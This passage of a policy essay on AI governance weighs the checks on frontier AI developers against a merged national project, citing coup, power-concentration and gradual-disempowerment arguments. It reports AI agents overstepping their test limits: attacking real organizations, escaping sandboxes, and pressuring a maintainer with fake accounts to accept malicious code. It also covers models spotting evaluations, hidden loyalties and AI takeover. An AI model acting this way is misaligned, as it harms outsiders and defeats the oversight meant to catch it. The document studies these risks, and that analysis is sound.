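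Nearly all the evidence that polycentric systems adapt comes from failures that people noticed and survived. Nepalese farmers could see every season whether water reached the last field, and Maine's lobster fishers could count their catch. Some AI failures allow the same kind of learning. A state that sets poor rules for medical chatbots will see complaints and lawsuits, and other states can avoid its mistake. But an AI system that hides its abilities until it can escape control would give no such warning, and society might not survive to revise the rules.

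The studies of autocracy concern entire states, in which a ruler controlled the army, the courts and the economy as well as the policy that failed. A single AI project inside a democracy would start with far less power, so Jones and Olken's figure of 1.5 percentage points does not apply to its director. China's information failure is more relevant. A team leader in a secret project may know that a safety test went badly and that the director has promised the president a working system by spring. If the director decides everyone's promotion, managers may soften the report as they pass it up. An inspector whose career the director cannot affect would do for the project some of what newspapers did for India, if the inspector could reach someone with the power to act.

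Poland's experience matters for how such inspectors and regulators change their own rules. It makes sense to let each of several overseers stop a dangerous model when a wrong approval would be irreversible, but letting each of them veto new safety standards would be a mistake. AI changes quickly, so the standards would soon be out of date, and a developer that benefited from the old ones would need only one friendly overseer to keep them. A majority of the overseers could update the standards while each kept its power to halt a particular model.

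## What now checks the leading AI developers

Centralizing AI development can weaken only the checks that developers face now, and some of these are already weak. A check protects the public best when the developer does not control it and it can stop a dangerous step rather than only expose it afterward. The clearest evidence that a check works is that a developer changed course because of it. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from several companies attacked other organizations' computer systems during safety and security tests. These attacks tested most of the existing checks.

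### Outside evaluators

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

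AISI published this within a week, including its own mistakes. Nobody had been monitoring the runs live, and the behavior continued from July 25 until the security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28. An evaluator can therefore create a danger of its own, as Sagan warned that extra guards at nuclear sites could. But the report also shows AISI's independence, since it embarrassed both a leading developer and the institute itself.

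Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack for AISI with simulated tools. They included up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, although when asked separately it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. They then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their behavior was being tested, so AISI could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed the problem or its models had become better at recognizing tests. If that trend continues, evaluators will find it harder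 to expose dangerous behavior.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It also built a monitor that blocks agents' attempts to break out of tests. AISI deserves only part of the credit for these changes, because Anthropic had reported three similar incidents of its own five days before AISI published its report.

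AISI still depends on the developers' cooperation because it has no legal power to demand a model or block a release. For the investigation, it agreed with Anthropic that only a few researchers could read the full records. Anthropic has also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with weakened safeguards to accept rules such as no internet access by default. The rules are sensible, but they mean that Anthropic sets conditions on how outsiders test its models.

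AISI could report what it found in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but could not block the model's release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests done before the public release, in which the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI alone decided to release it anyway. That decision may have been reasonable, since AISI had again switched off the filters meant to block such attacks.

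Private researchers can also expose AI behavior that developers have missed. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the independent laboratory Transluce discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI had not noticed this but later confirmed it.

### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, inspect its models and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. A company with $50 billion in sales might accept a $1.5 billion fine to stay ahead of its rivals, but it would find losing the whole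 European market much harder to accept.

The European Commission does not answer to American voters or the American president, so a developer that has won over the US government still has to satisfy the Commission. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's incidents, including whether they had affected any organizations in the EU. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So far the EU has obtained answers but has not visibly changed what either company does.

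The EU's powers may not cover the most dangerous stage, testing before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because they occurred during testing and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the EU will be able to restrict what developers sell in Europe, but not what they do with their strongest models before release.

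A foreign government also has to find out that an incident happened. Görgen wrote that in June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. Australia had no right to inspect, so it depended on OpenAI's willingness to report.

### The Pentagon and the courts

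The American government has put heavy pressure on one developer, Anthropic, over military use of its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defense contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

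The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) describes that ruling as a finding of unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026) and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

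The two rulings reached opposite results but do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern different laws. In both cases, judges whom the president could not dismiss made the government defend its reasons. But the government needed to win only one of the cases to keep Claude out of military work. A state with several legal tools is hard to restrain if any one of them is enough, just as a developer is hard to restrain if it can choose among several regulators.

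The dispute also shows a developer acting as a check on the state. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had other customers, and it went to court instead of giving in. But its refusal offered limited protection because the Pentagon could buy from a competitor. Having several developers makes it possible for one to refuse, but the government would be denied a use of AI only if all of them did.

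Other federal pressure has pushed developers to go faster. According to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), President Trump threatened frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an industry-wide investigation into AI's harms to consumers, which could restrain developers. But its chairman also sits on a task force that Trump appointed to manage relations with the same companies, and an FTC official said that America must win the AI race. The FTC might therefore punish either reckless developers or cautious ones.

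### The White House accord

AI executives signed a voluntary, "morally binding" accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. It encourages each company to set internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which is each company's own board of directors, according to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Görgen pointed out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The speaker of the House mentioned "consequences" for breaking the accord but did not specify them.

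The accord has some value, because an outside auditor may tell directors about problems that managers would prefer to hide. But this check is weaker at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its directors report to the person they are supposed to supervise. A board's duty is also mainly to shareholders, who would bear little of the harm from a pandemic that started with their company's model.

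OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also creating the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. They modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objected that FINRA works because the SEC oversees it, while nobody would oversee the new authority. Görgen also noted that OpenAI left the Australian break-in off a list of incidents it published with its own reporting protocol.

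### Rivals and downloadable models

Competing developers have no authority over one another, but one company's admission can lead another to look for the same fault. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records without an order from a regulator, and it found the three incidents that it reported on July 30. According to Anthropic's assessment of those incidents, the company later used Claude to review 9.2 million test records that a first scan had flagged. That review, which no regulator ordered either, found the four incidents Anthropic knew of by then and no others as severe.

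Although one company's disclosure improved safety at another, competition probably also made the original Hugging Face breach more likely by giving OpenAI a reason to rush testing. Months before the breach, OpenAI employees warned managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to a *New York Times* report that Görgen cited.

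Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a different kind of competitor because their developers cannot take them back. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

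Open-weight models limit a leading developer's power over its customers. If Anthropic or OpenAI cut off a newspaper, or charged it ten times as much, the newspaper could run Kimi on rented chips and be only about three months behind. Scientists can also study the internals of a downloaded model and publish what they find without asking the company that made it. As long as open-weight models stay close behind the leading ones, no company can be the only one with a given level of ability for long.

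Open-weight models are a weaker check on the leading developers than a three-month lag suggests. Raschka compared models that the public can use, but developers often use new models internally first. If a company works with a model for four months before releasing it, an open-weight model three months behind the public version is seven months behind the company. The same delay matters more when progress is faster. A model three months behind has 71 percent of the leader's ability if some measure of ability doubles every six months, but only 12.5 percent if it doubles every month.

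People with equally good models can still have unequal power, because those with more compute can run many more copies. A university with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for example, would have less than a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The best open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, and the supply could end if those companies or the Chinese government decided to stop publishing them.

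The main weakness of open-weight models as a check on developers is that they give no one the power to inspect or halt anything. Anyone can use them, including people who remove their safety training. They therefore protect well against a company that abuses its customers or tries to keep AI to itself, but they make it harder to contain an ability that would help someone start a pandemic.

### Employees

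On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A developer cannot train a model without its employees, and they know things that no inspector does. But they depend on the company for their salaries, and often hold shares that would lose value in a slowdown.

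The letter has changed what companies say more than what they do. Anthropic wrote in August that some of its senior leaders had signed and that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way to pace development together. Leaders' signatures make the letter more influential but weaker as evidence that staff can restrain an unwilling employer. The warnings inside OpenAI are a better test, and managers overrode them. California's SB 53 now protects employees at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

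Staff have more influence when they can leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because Microsoft had offered them jobs. It also overrode another check, the board, which had been set up to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors. Employees can restrain whoever runs a developer, but they won't always do so for the sake of safety.

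### Competition law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

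The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Similar speeches by several executives are not enough by themselves, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new law, even one that would reduce competition. A private agreement to delay releases would be much riskier legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

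Antitrust law is affecting developers' behavior, or at least giving them a reason for inaction. Austin wrote that frontier companies had spent weeks calling it the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The White House accord approves regular meetings on safety standards, which Austin compared to a soft waiver. But because the accord is not a statute, it would not prevent customers from suing. It also leaves the administration free to permit the cooperation it likes and threaten the companies over a slowdown.

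Competition law is an unusually independent check, because any injured customer can start a case and a judge decides it. It can stop companies from dividing up a market or using safety as an excuse to keep prices high, but it can't stop a single company from releasing a dangerous model. It may also discourage companies from pausing together when that would help in an emergency. A law that authorized a specific kind of pause, supervised by a public agency, would remove that deterrent without letting the companies decide for themselves when to stop competing.

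### How a financial bust could remove competitors

The number of developers may fall even if governments adopt no safety measures. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

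American railroads borrowed heavily to build more track than their traffic could pay for. After the financial panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. The track was still useful, so bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganized and combined the failed companies. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the mileage.

AI could follow a similar path. A developer that spends more than it earns needs investors to cover the difference. If they lose confidence, it has to train smaller models, find a buyer or close. Its chips and staff would still be valuable to companies with cash. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, so they could keep developing it and buy what others had to sell. The cloud companies that own most AI chips would also be in a strong position, because a failing developer may owe them money.

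A bust would not have to end this way. After the telephone and internet crash of 2000 to 2002, cheap fiber-optic cable from bankrupt companies helped new internet businesses grow, and cheap chips could do the same for universities and start-ups. Courts can also block mergers. In 1904 the Supreme Court broke up a company that had combined two of the largest railroads in the Northwest. But antitrust authorities often allow a merger when a failing company would otherwise close.

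A takeover during a crash would remove a competitor without adding an overseer, whereas a licensing law would at least create an agency to supervise the remaining companies. A fair comparison should therefore not assume there will still be five leading developers if governments do nothing.

### Which checks need several developers

The table covers the main checks as of early December 2026. A check counts as needing several developers if it would have little or no force with only one.

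| Check | Who controls it | What it can do | What it has changed | Does it need several developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Governments and private laboratories, but developers grant much of the access | Expose | Contributed to Anthropic's pauses in testing and training | No, though comparing developers helps |
| European Union | European Commission | Fine a developer or restrict its sales in the EU | Nothing visible yet, beyond replies to its questions | No, though restricting one company costs less if others can serve its customers |
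| US executive branch | The president | Withhold contracts, investigate and sue | Cost Anthropic military business, but not its conditions on military use | Partly, since the Pentagon can press one supplier harder if it has others |
| Courts | Judges | Stop unlawful acts by companies or the government, once someone sues | Overturned one of the Pentagon's two designations | No |
| White House accord | The companies' own boards | Let a board restrain its executives | Nothing known | No |
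| Rivals | Competing companies | Attract customers and staff, and reveal faults by comparison | Led Anthropic to search its records, but also encouraged haste | Yes |
| Open-weight models | Mostly Chinese companies, until they publish the weights | Give users and scientists an alternative | Limit how long a lead over the public lasts | Yes, unless the only developer publishes its weights |
| Employees | The employees | Warn, refuse to work or leave | Reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023, but failed to improve monitoring there before the 2026 breach | For leaving, yes; for warning, no |
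| Competition law | Agencies, private plaintiffs and courts | Stop agreements and mergers | Made companies wary of coordinating a slowdown | Yes |

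## Whether a single AI project could be held in check

Merging a country's frontier developers into one project would leave its courts and legislature in place but would end competition for customers and staff. Critics of a merger argue that nobody could reliably restrain the resulting project. Their argument has four premises:

1. Without rivals, few people outside the project would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
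2. The project's internal limits would be policies that its leaders or the government could reverse, whereas competitors restrain a developer whether it wants them or not.
3. AI workers could replace the soldiers, officials and staff whose refusal to cooperate has restrained rulers in the past.
4. A small group that gained power this way might keep it permanently.

The critics fear extreme power concentration, in which a small group can get its way even when everyone else resists. The quickest route is an AI-enabled coup, in which people use AI systems to seize control of a state illegally. The first two premises come mainly from Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note on merging Western AGI development. They developed the third with Lukas Finnveden in the April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*.

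### Rivals who could expose wrongdoing

Hadshar and Davidson worried that someone inside a single project could give its models a secret loyalty. Such a model behaves normally in tests and everyday use but serves one person when an opportunity comes. If it wrote software for government ministries, for example, it could leave that person a hidden way into every system. Finding the loyalty would take people who understand how developers train models and have a reason to look. A competitor's researchers have that understanding, and they have a reason to look because a scandal would win their company customers.

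However, rivals can only test a competitor's public model. They can't read its weights or training records. After OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic searched only its own records. Employees who change companies probably know more than competitors can learn from outside, but a merger would end such moves. Independent laboratories such as Transluce can supply some of the missing expertise, but a secret project could refuse them access.

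A government might remove a central AI project's rivals without banning them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such a project, warned that the project could monopolize the necessary computing power, creating a "de-facto ban" on outside frontier training. Developers could challenge a legal ban in court, but they would have much less to challenge if they could not get enough chips.

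### Limits that leaders could reverse

Hadshar and Davidson considered ways to restrain a single project. The law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies, and could require it to publish its risk analyses. The law could also let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But they wrote that all these limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that stops selling its best model soon loses customers to a rival, whereas a government project that stopped might lose nothing it needed.

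Everyone outside the project would have weaker AI. A newspaper investigating the project might have to use a model two years older than the one the project used to answer the newspaper's questions. Hadshar and Davidson therefore counted reduced access to AI as a form of power concentration in itself, even if nobody at the project broke a law.

Many laws last, although a legislature can repeal them. Limits that Congress wrote and courts enforced would be much harder to reverse than a director's promise. Competition can also end, through a merger or a financial crash. Enforcing limits against a project that has become very powerful is a harder problem than making them last. A court order works because police officers, bank employees and civil servants carry it out, and they could do little if the project no longer depended on them.

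### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, and a commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had voted unanimously to end martial law. In the Kapp Putsch of 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin, but civil servants refused to work for the new government, a general strike shut down the city, and the coup collapsed after four days.

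Suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 90 percent. The real difference is smaller, because frightened people often act alike and one refusal may not stop the plan. But a thousand copies of one model would provide even less protection than a thousand frightened people, because the copies would probably all respond the same way.

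Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could openly replace staff with AI workers that obey the leader personally, such as an automated army that follows the president's orders rather than the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the army trusts. A few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A single project would make all three easier, because it would supply every institution with AI and nobody outside it would have a comparable model.

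Every army still needs soldiers, and building one that doesn't would take time and be hard to hide. But AI can replace people in offices and hacking operations much sooner. AI may also strengthen the people who resist. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) described how citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He presented this as one possibility and a future like George Orwell's *1984* as another. For the hopeful version, citizens need good AI, which several competing sellers are more likely to provide than one government project.

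AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders. If a developer trained its models to do so, every copy would refuse at once, which might restrain a ruler better than soldiers do. In a single project, however, the people giving the orders might also control the training.

### Whether the result would be permanent

Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, officials changed sides, economies failed or foreign armies won. In *Extreme power concentration*, an introductory article for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argued that power concentrated through AI would probably reinforce itself, because those in charge could use their AI advantage to secure their regime. AI systems don't grow old, and a dying ruler could pass on an AI security force that never defects. An automated economy could also keep running without popular support.

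This is the most speculative premise, because nobody has seen such a regime. A national project would still have foreign rivals, a thief might copy its models, and its leaders might turn on one another. A worldwide monopoly would have no foreign rivals, so the danger that it becomes permanent is greater. If the damage were reversible, the argument against a merger would be much weaker, because a bad project might resemble the Atomic Energy Commission, which did real harm before Congress abolished it.

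### What Hadshar and Davidson concluded

Hadshar and Davidson judged that centralizing Western AGI development is "probably net bad" because they thought the gains in safety and security probably would not outweigh the added danger from concentrated power. They also called the question "very unclear" and said that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

Hadshar and Davidson listed several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be secure enough, or someone might design a single project with strong protection against coups, though they had seen no convincing design. They put the probability of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, at less than 10 percent. Many others in the field think it is higher, and they had not modeled the tradeoff between this risk and the risk of power concentration.

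They thought that how good either arrangement was mattered more than the number of projects. Both depend on the same government, and a government that could not regulate five companies competently would probably not run a single project competently either.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post in Forethought's newsletter under the name nonplus, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If there were a 40 percent chance of both happening, this danger would add about 9 percentage points to the overall risk. The 23 percent figure is closer to an informed opinion than to a measurement, because it comes from one person's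 intuitive guesses and a simple model built on more of them, with wide ranges.

Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company has to overcome its own government. The estimate does not compare one project with several. But a single national project would put a head of government much closer to the most capable AI, which is a reason to expect the risk involving heads of government to increase.

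Let *m* be the probability that people lose control of advanced AI, and *c* the probability that a small group takes permanent power if they keep control. The chance of avoiding both disasters is (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*). Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 20 percent with several developers and 30 percent with one, and that merging the developers lowers *m*. The table gives the probability that at least one of the two disasters happens.

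| Chance of losing control with several developers | Several developers | One project that removes a fifth of that risk | One project that removes half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 36% | 34% |
| 25% | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| 50% | 60% | 58% | 48% |

With these numbers, a merger that removes half the risk of losing control is worthwhile once that risk exceeds about 22 percent. If it removes only a fifth, the risk has to exceed about 42 percent. Someone who thinks misalignment is as unlikely as Hadshar and Davidson do should oppose the merger in either case. The calculation treats the two disasters as equally bad, so someone who thinks human extinction is much worse than dictatorship would accept the merger at a lower risk.

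### Concentration without a central project

Even if several companies develop AI separately, one may still become dominant. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of a few months could be enough if AI began to speed up AI research enormously. For example, if AI researchers made a year's worth of today's progress every month, a company that reached this stage three months before its competitors would lead them by three years' worth of today's progress when they reached it.

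The government might then depend on the company it was supposed to restrain. Only AI can find some software flaws fast enough to stop an attacker who also uses AI, and Cotra expected police forces and armies to come to depend on AI in the same way. If one company's models far surpassed all others, the public might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the United States military.

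The 8 percent estimate for company leaders rests on the opposite expectation, that a government will notice a company becoming too powerful and stop it. The government can do this by arresting executives or cutting off a data center's electricity. But it would have to act before it came to depend on the company, and it might not know how capable an unreleased model was. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalize the companies, with the president's administration deciding the models' values.

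Cotra doubted that keeping several companies evenly matched would solve the problem. It would be hard to arrange, and a closer race would leave each company less time for safety work. She also pointed out that developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so the models running two rival armies could both be misaligned and cooperate against both governments. Separate ownership would not protect against a failure caused by shared training methods.

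Economic pressure alone would not necessarily leave only one developer. Forethought reasoned that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. For example, if a project cost $100 billion and earned $300 billion, there would be room for a second. This is some reason to expect competition to survive even when training is very expensive, but a second developer could cover its costs and still be years behind the first.

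Several developers may also serve the same government. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, imagined the three largest AI companies selling data that a government used for surveillance. In that case, competition would only lower the price of surveillance. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, called the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a "warning shot".

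A president who wanted help with something illegal might find a partner more easily among several companies than if there were only one. If each of five companies had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is only 33 percent, compared with 80 percent for a single company that was just as independent. But the companies that refused would have AI comparable to that of the company that agreed, and they could warn the public or help others defend themselves. A national project would probably also be less independent than a private company, since the president might choose its director. Having separate developers therefore protects better against a plan that others can still defeat after it starts than against one that needs only a single company's help to succeed.

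### A project shared between governments

A multilateral project might restrain the leading country better than that country's own companies do. Its foreign scientists would not depend on the host country's president for their careers, and partner governments could require their consent for major decisions. Those governments would have more influence if they controlled something the project needed, as the Netherlands does through ASML and Taiwan through TSMC.

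Britain's part in the Manhattan Project is a warning that a partner can lose its right of consent when it doesn't control the weapons. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, a month before the bombing of Hiroshima. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most technical cooperation with Britain. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948. It had scientists in the project and a signed promise, but the plants and the finished bombs were in the United States.

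A partner today would be in a similar position if all the chips and model weights were in one country. The partner could withhold future supplies, which might restrain a project that still needed years of new chips, but not one that was months from superintelligence. Partners might also want the same thing as the host. For example, allies trying to stay ahead of China could all agree to hide a failed safety test.

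### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose power over their institutions even if nobody tried to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. People control these institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the institutions need their work, which is easy to overlook because that need has never been absent. Even a government that holds no elections loses its tax revenue and its army if it starves its workers.

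AI could remove that influence gradually, through decisions that are each reasonable on their own. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one whose AI managers are cheaper and faster. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs stop training for them, so employers rely even more on AI. About 60 percent of American national income has gone to labor for over a century. As that share falls, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse.

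Governments would change for the same reason. Income and payroll taxes on individuals now supply more than four-fifths of United States federal revenue, most of it from wages. Kulveit and colleagues argued that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented. A mild form of this already exists in some oil states, where oil money makes rulers less dependent on taxpayers, but those states still need human soldiers and officials.

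Having several developers would not prevent gradual disempowerment and might speed it up. Five companies competing to sell AI workers would make those workers cheaper and better, so more employers would switch to them. Rivals would have no wrongdoing to expose, because no developer would need to misbehave for this to happen. A single project could slow the change by limiting sales, but its profits might also become the state's main source of income, which would make the government even less dependent on its citizens.

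Hadshar has also come to emphasize gradual change more than deliberate coups. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she described a future in which the United States still holds elections and the candidate who promises the most generous benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Her scenario leaves a few humans in power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues thought that much of that power might pass to AI systems, including from the people who believed they were in charge.

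Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out social conflict. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and resist, often before the technology arrives. He argued that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause an upheaval that changed the technology's course. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that countries and companies that hold back will lose ground to those that do not, which makes resistance difficult to sustain. Resistance probably has its best chance early, while a strike can still stop production.

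### How the speed of progress changes the comparison

Most of these arguments depend on how fast AI improves. Hadshar wrote that one developer might gain a huge advantage if there were an intelligence explosion, the rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI. If progress stays near today's pace, customers and staff can move to a competitor a few months behind, and courts and legislatures have years to respond. A merger would then remove working checks, so the case against it is strong.

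If AI progress becomes very fast, the leading company may outgrow its competitors even without a merger. The alternatives would then be a dominant company with few legal limits or a government project with formal limits that may not hold. In that case a merger weakens checks on power less, because competition would soon have stopped restraining the leader anyway. A merger could even strengthen those checks if the government project answered to several authorities and the company would otherwise have answered to none.

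In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over within that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent with no time limit, so Christiano has more reason than they do to accept some concentration of power in exchange for safety. But he mainly asked developers to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, and this pause does not require a merger.

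Very fast progress also leaves less time to make a single project accountable. After commercial nuclear power began, Congress took more than a decade to separate regulating its safety from promoting its use. If superintelligence were a year away, a merger that took eighteen months to organize would come too late. If the merger took only six weeks, the combined project would probably begin before anyone had settled who could stop it.

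## Arrangements that centralize some functions and divide others

Before creating a central AI project, governments could decide who may stop it. They could also centralize only the functions where extra actors add danger and leave the rest divided. Five designs try to do this. They differ in who may go ahead, who may stop them, who appoints the overseers, and what keeps the rules in force when a powerful member finds them inconvenient.

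### Nested tiers and the water court of Valencia

Elinor Ostrom looked for the rules that had let farmers, fishers and villagers share water, fish and forests for centuries without ruining them. As she recalled in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, she found eight general principles rather than a common set of rules. One of them, for large systems, is to nest authorities in tiers, so that small units decide what concerns only their own members and larger ones handle how the small units affect each other. Of 33 later studies that tested the eight principles, 73 percent supported them at least moderately and one strongly contradicted them.

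One of Ostrom's examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990) was the irrigated land around Valencia, Spain. The farmers on each canal elect a syndic, who must farm land on that canal, to enforce its rules. Every Thursday the syndics meet outside the cathedral as a court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, to hear complaints about offences such as taking water on the wrong day. The syndic of the canal involved takes no part in the deliberation, according to the Water Tribunal of Valencia's *Operation*. If the accused farms on the right bank of the river, syndics from the left bank propose the sentence, and vice versa. The court applies the rules of the accused's canal, and nobody can appeal. According to the court's *History*, a syndic who was himself accused once took off his judge's smock, stood trial and then returned to his seat.

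Each canal therefore makes its own rules, but its neighbors judge whether someone broke them. One irrigation community, Moncada, covers more than half of the irrigated land, according to Trawick, Ortega-Reig and Palau-Salvador (2014) in *Encounters with the moral economy of water*. It takes its water upstream of the others and has its own tribunal. When Moncada and the other canals disagree over water, a commissioner above both decides. The system needs this tier because Moncada could otherwise leave the other canals without water.

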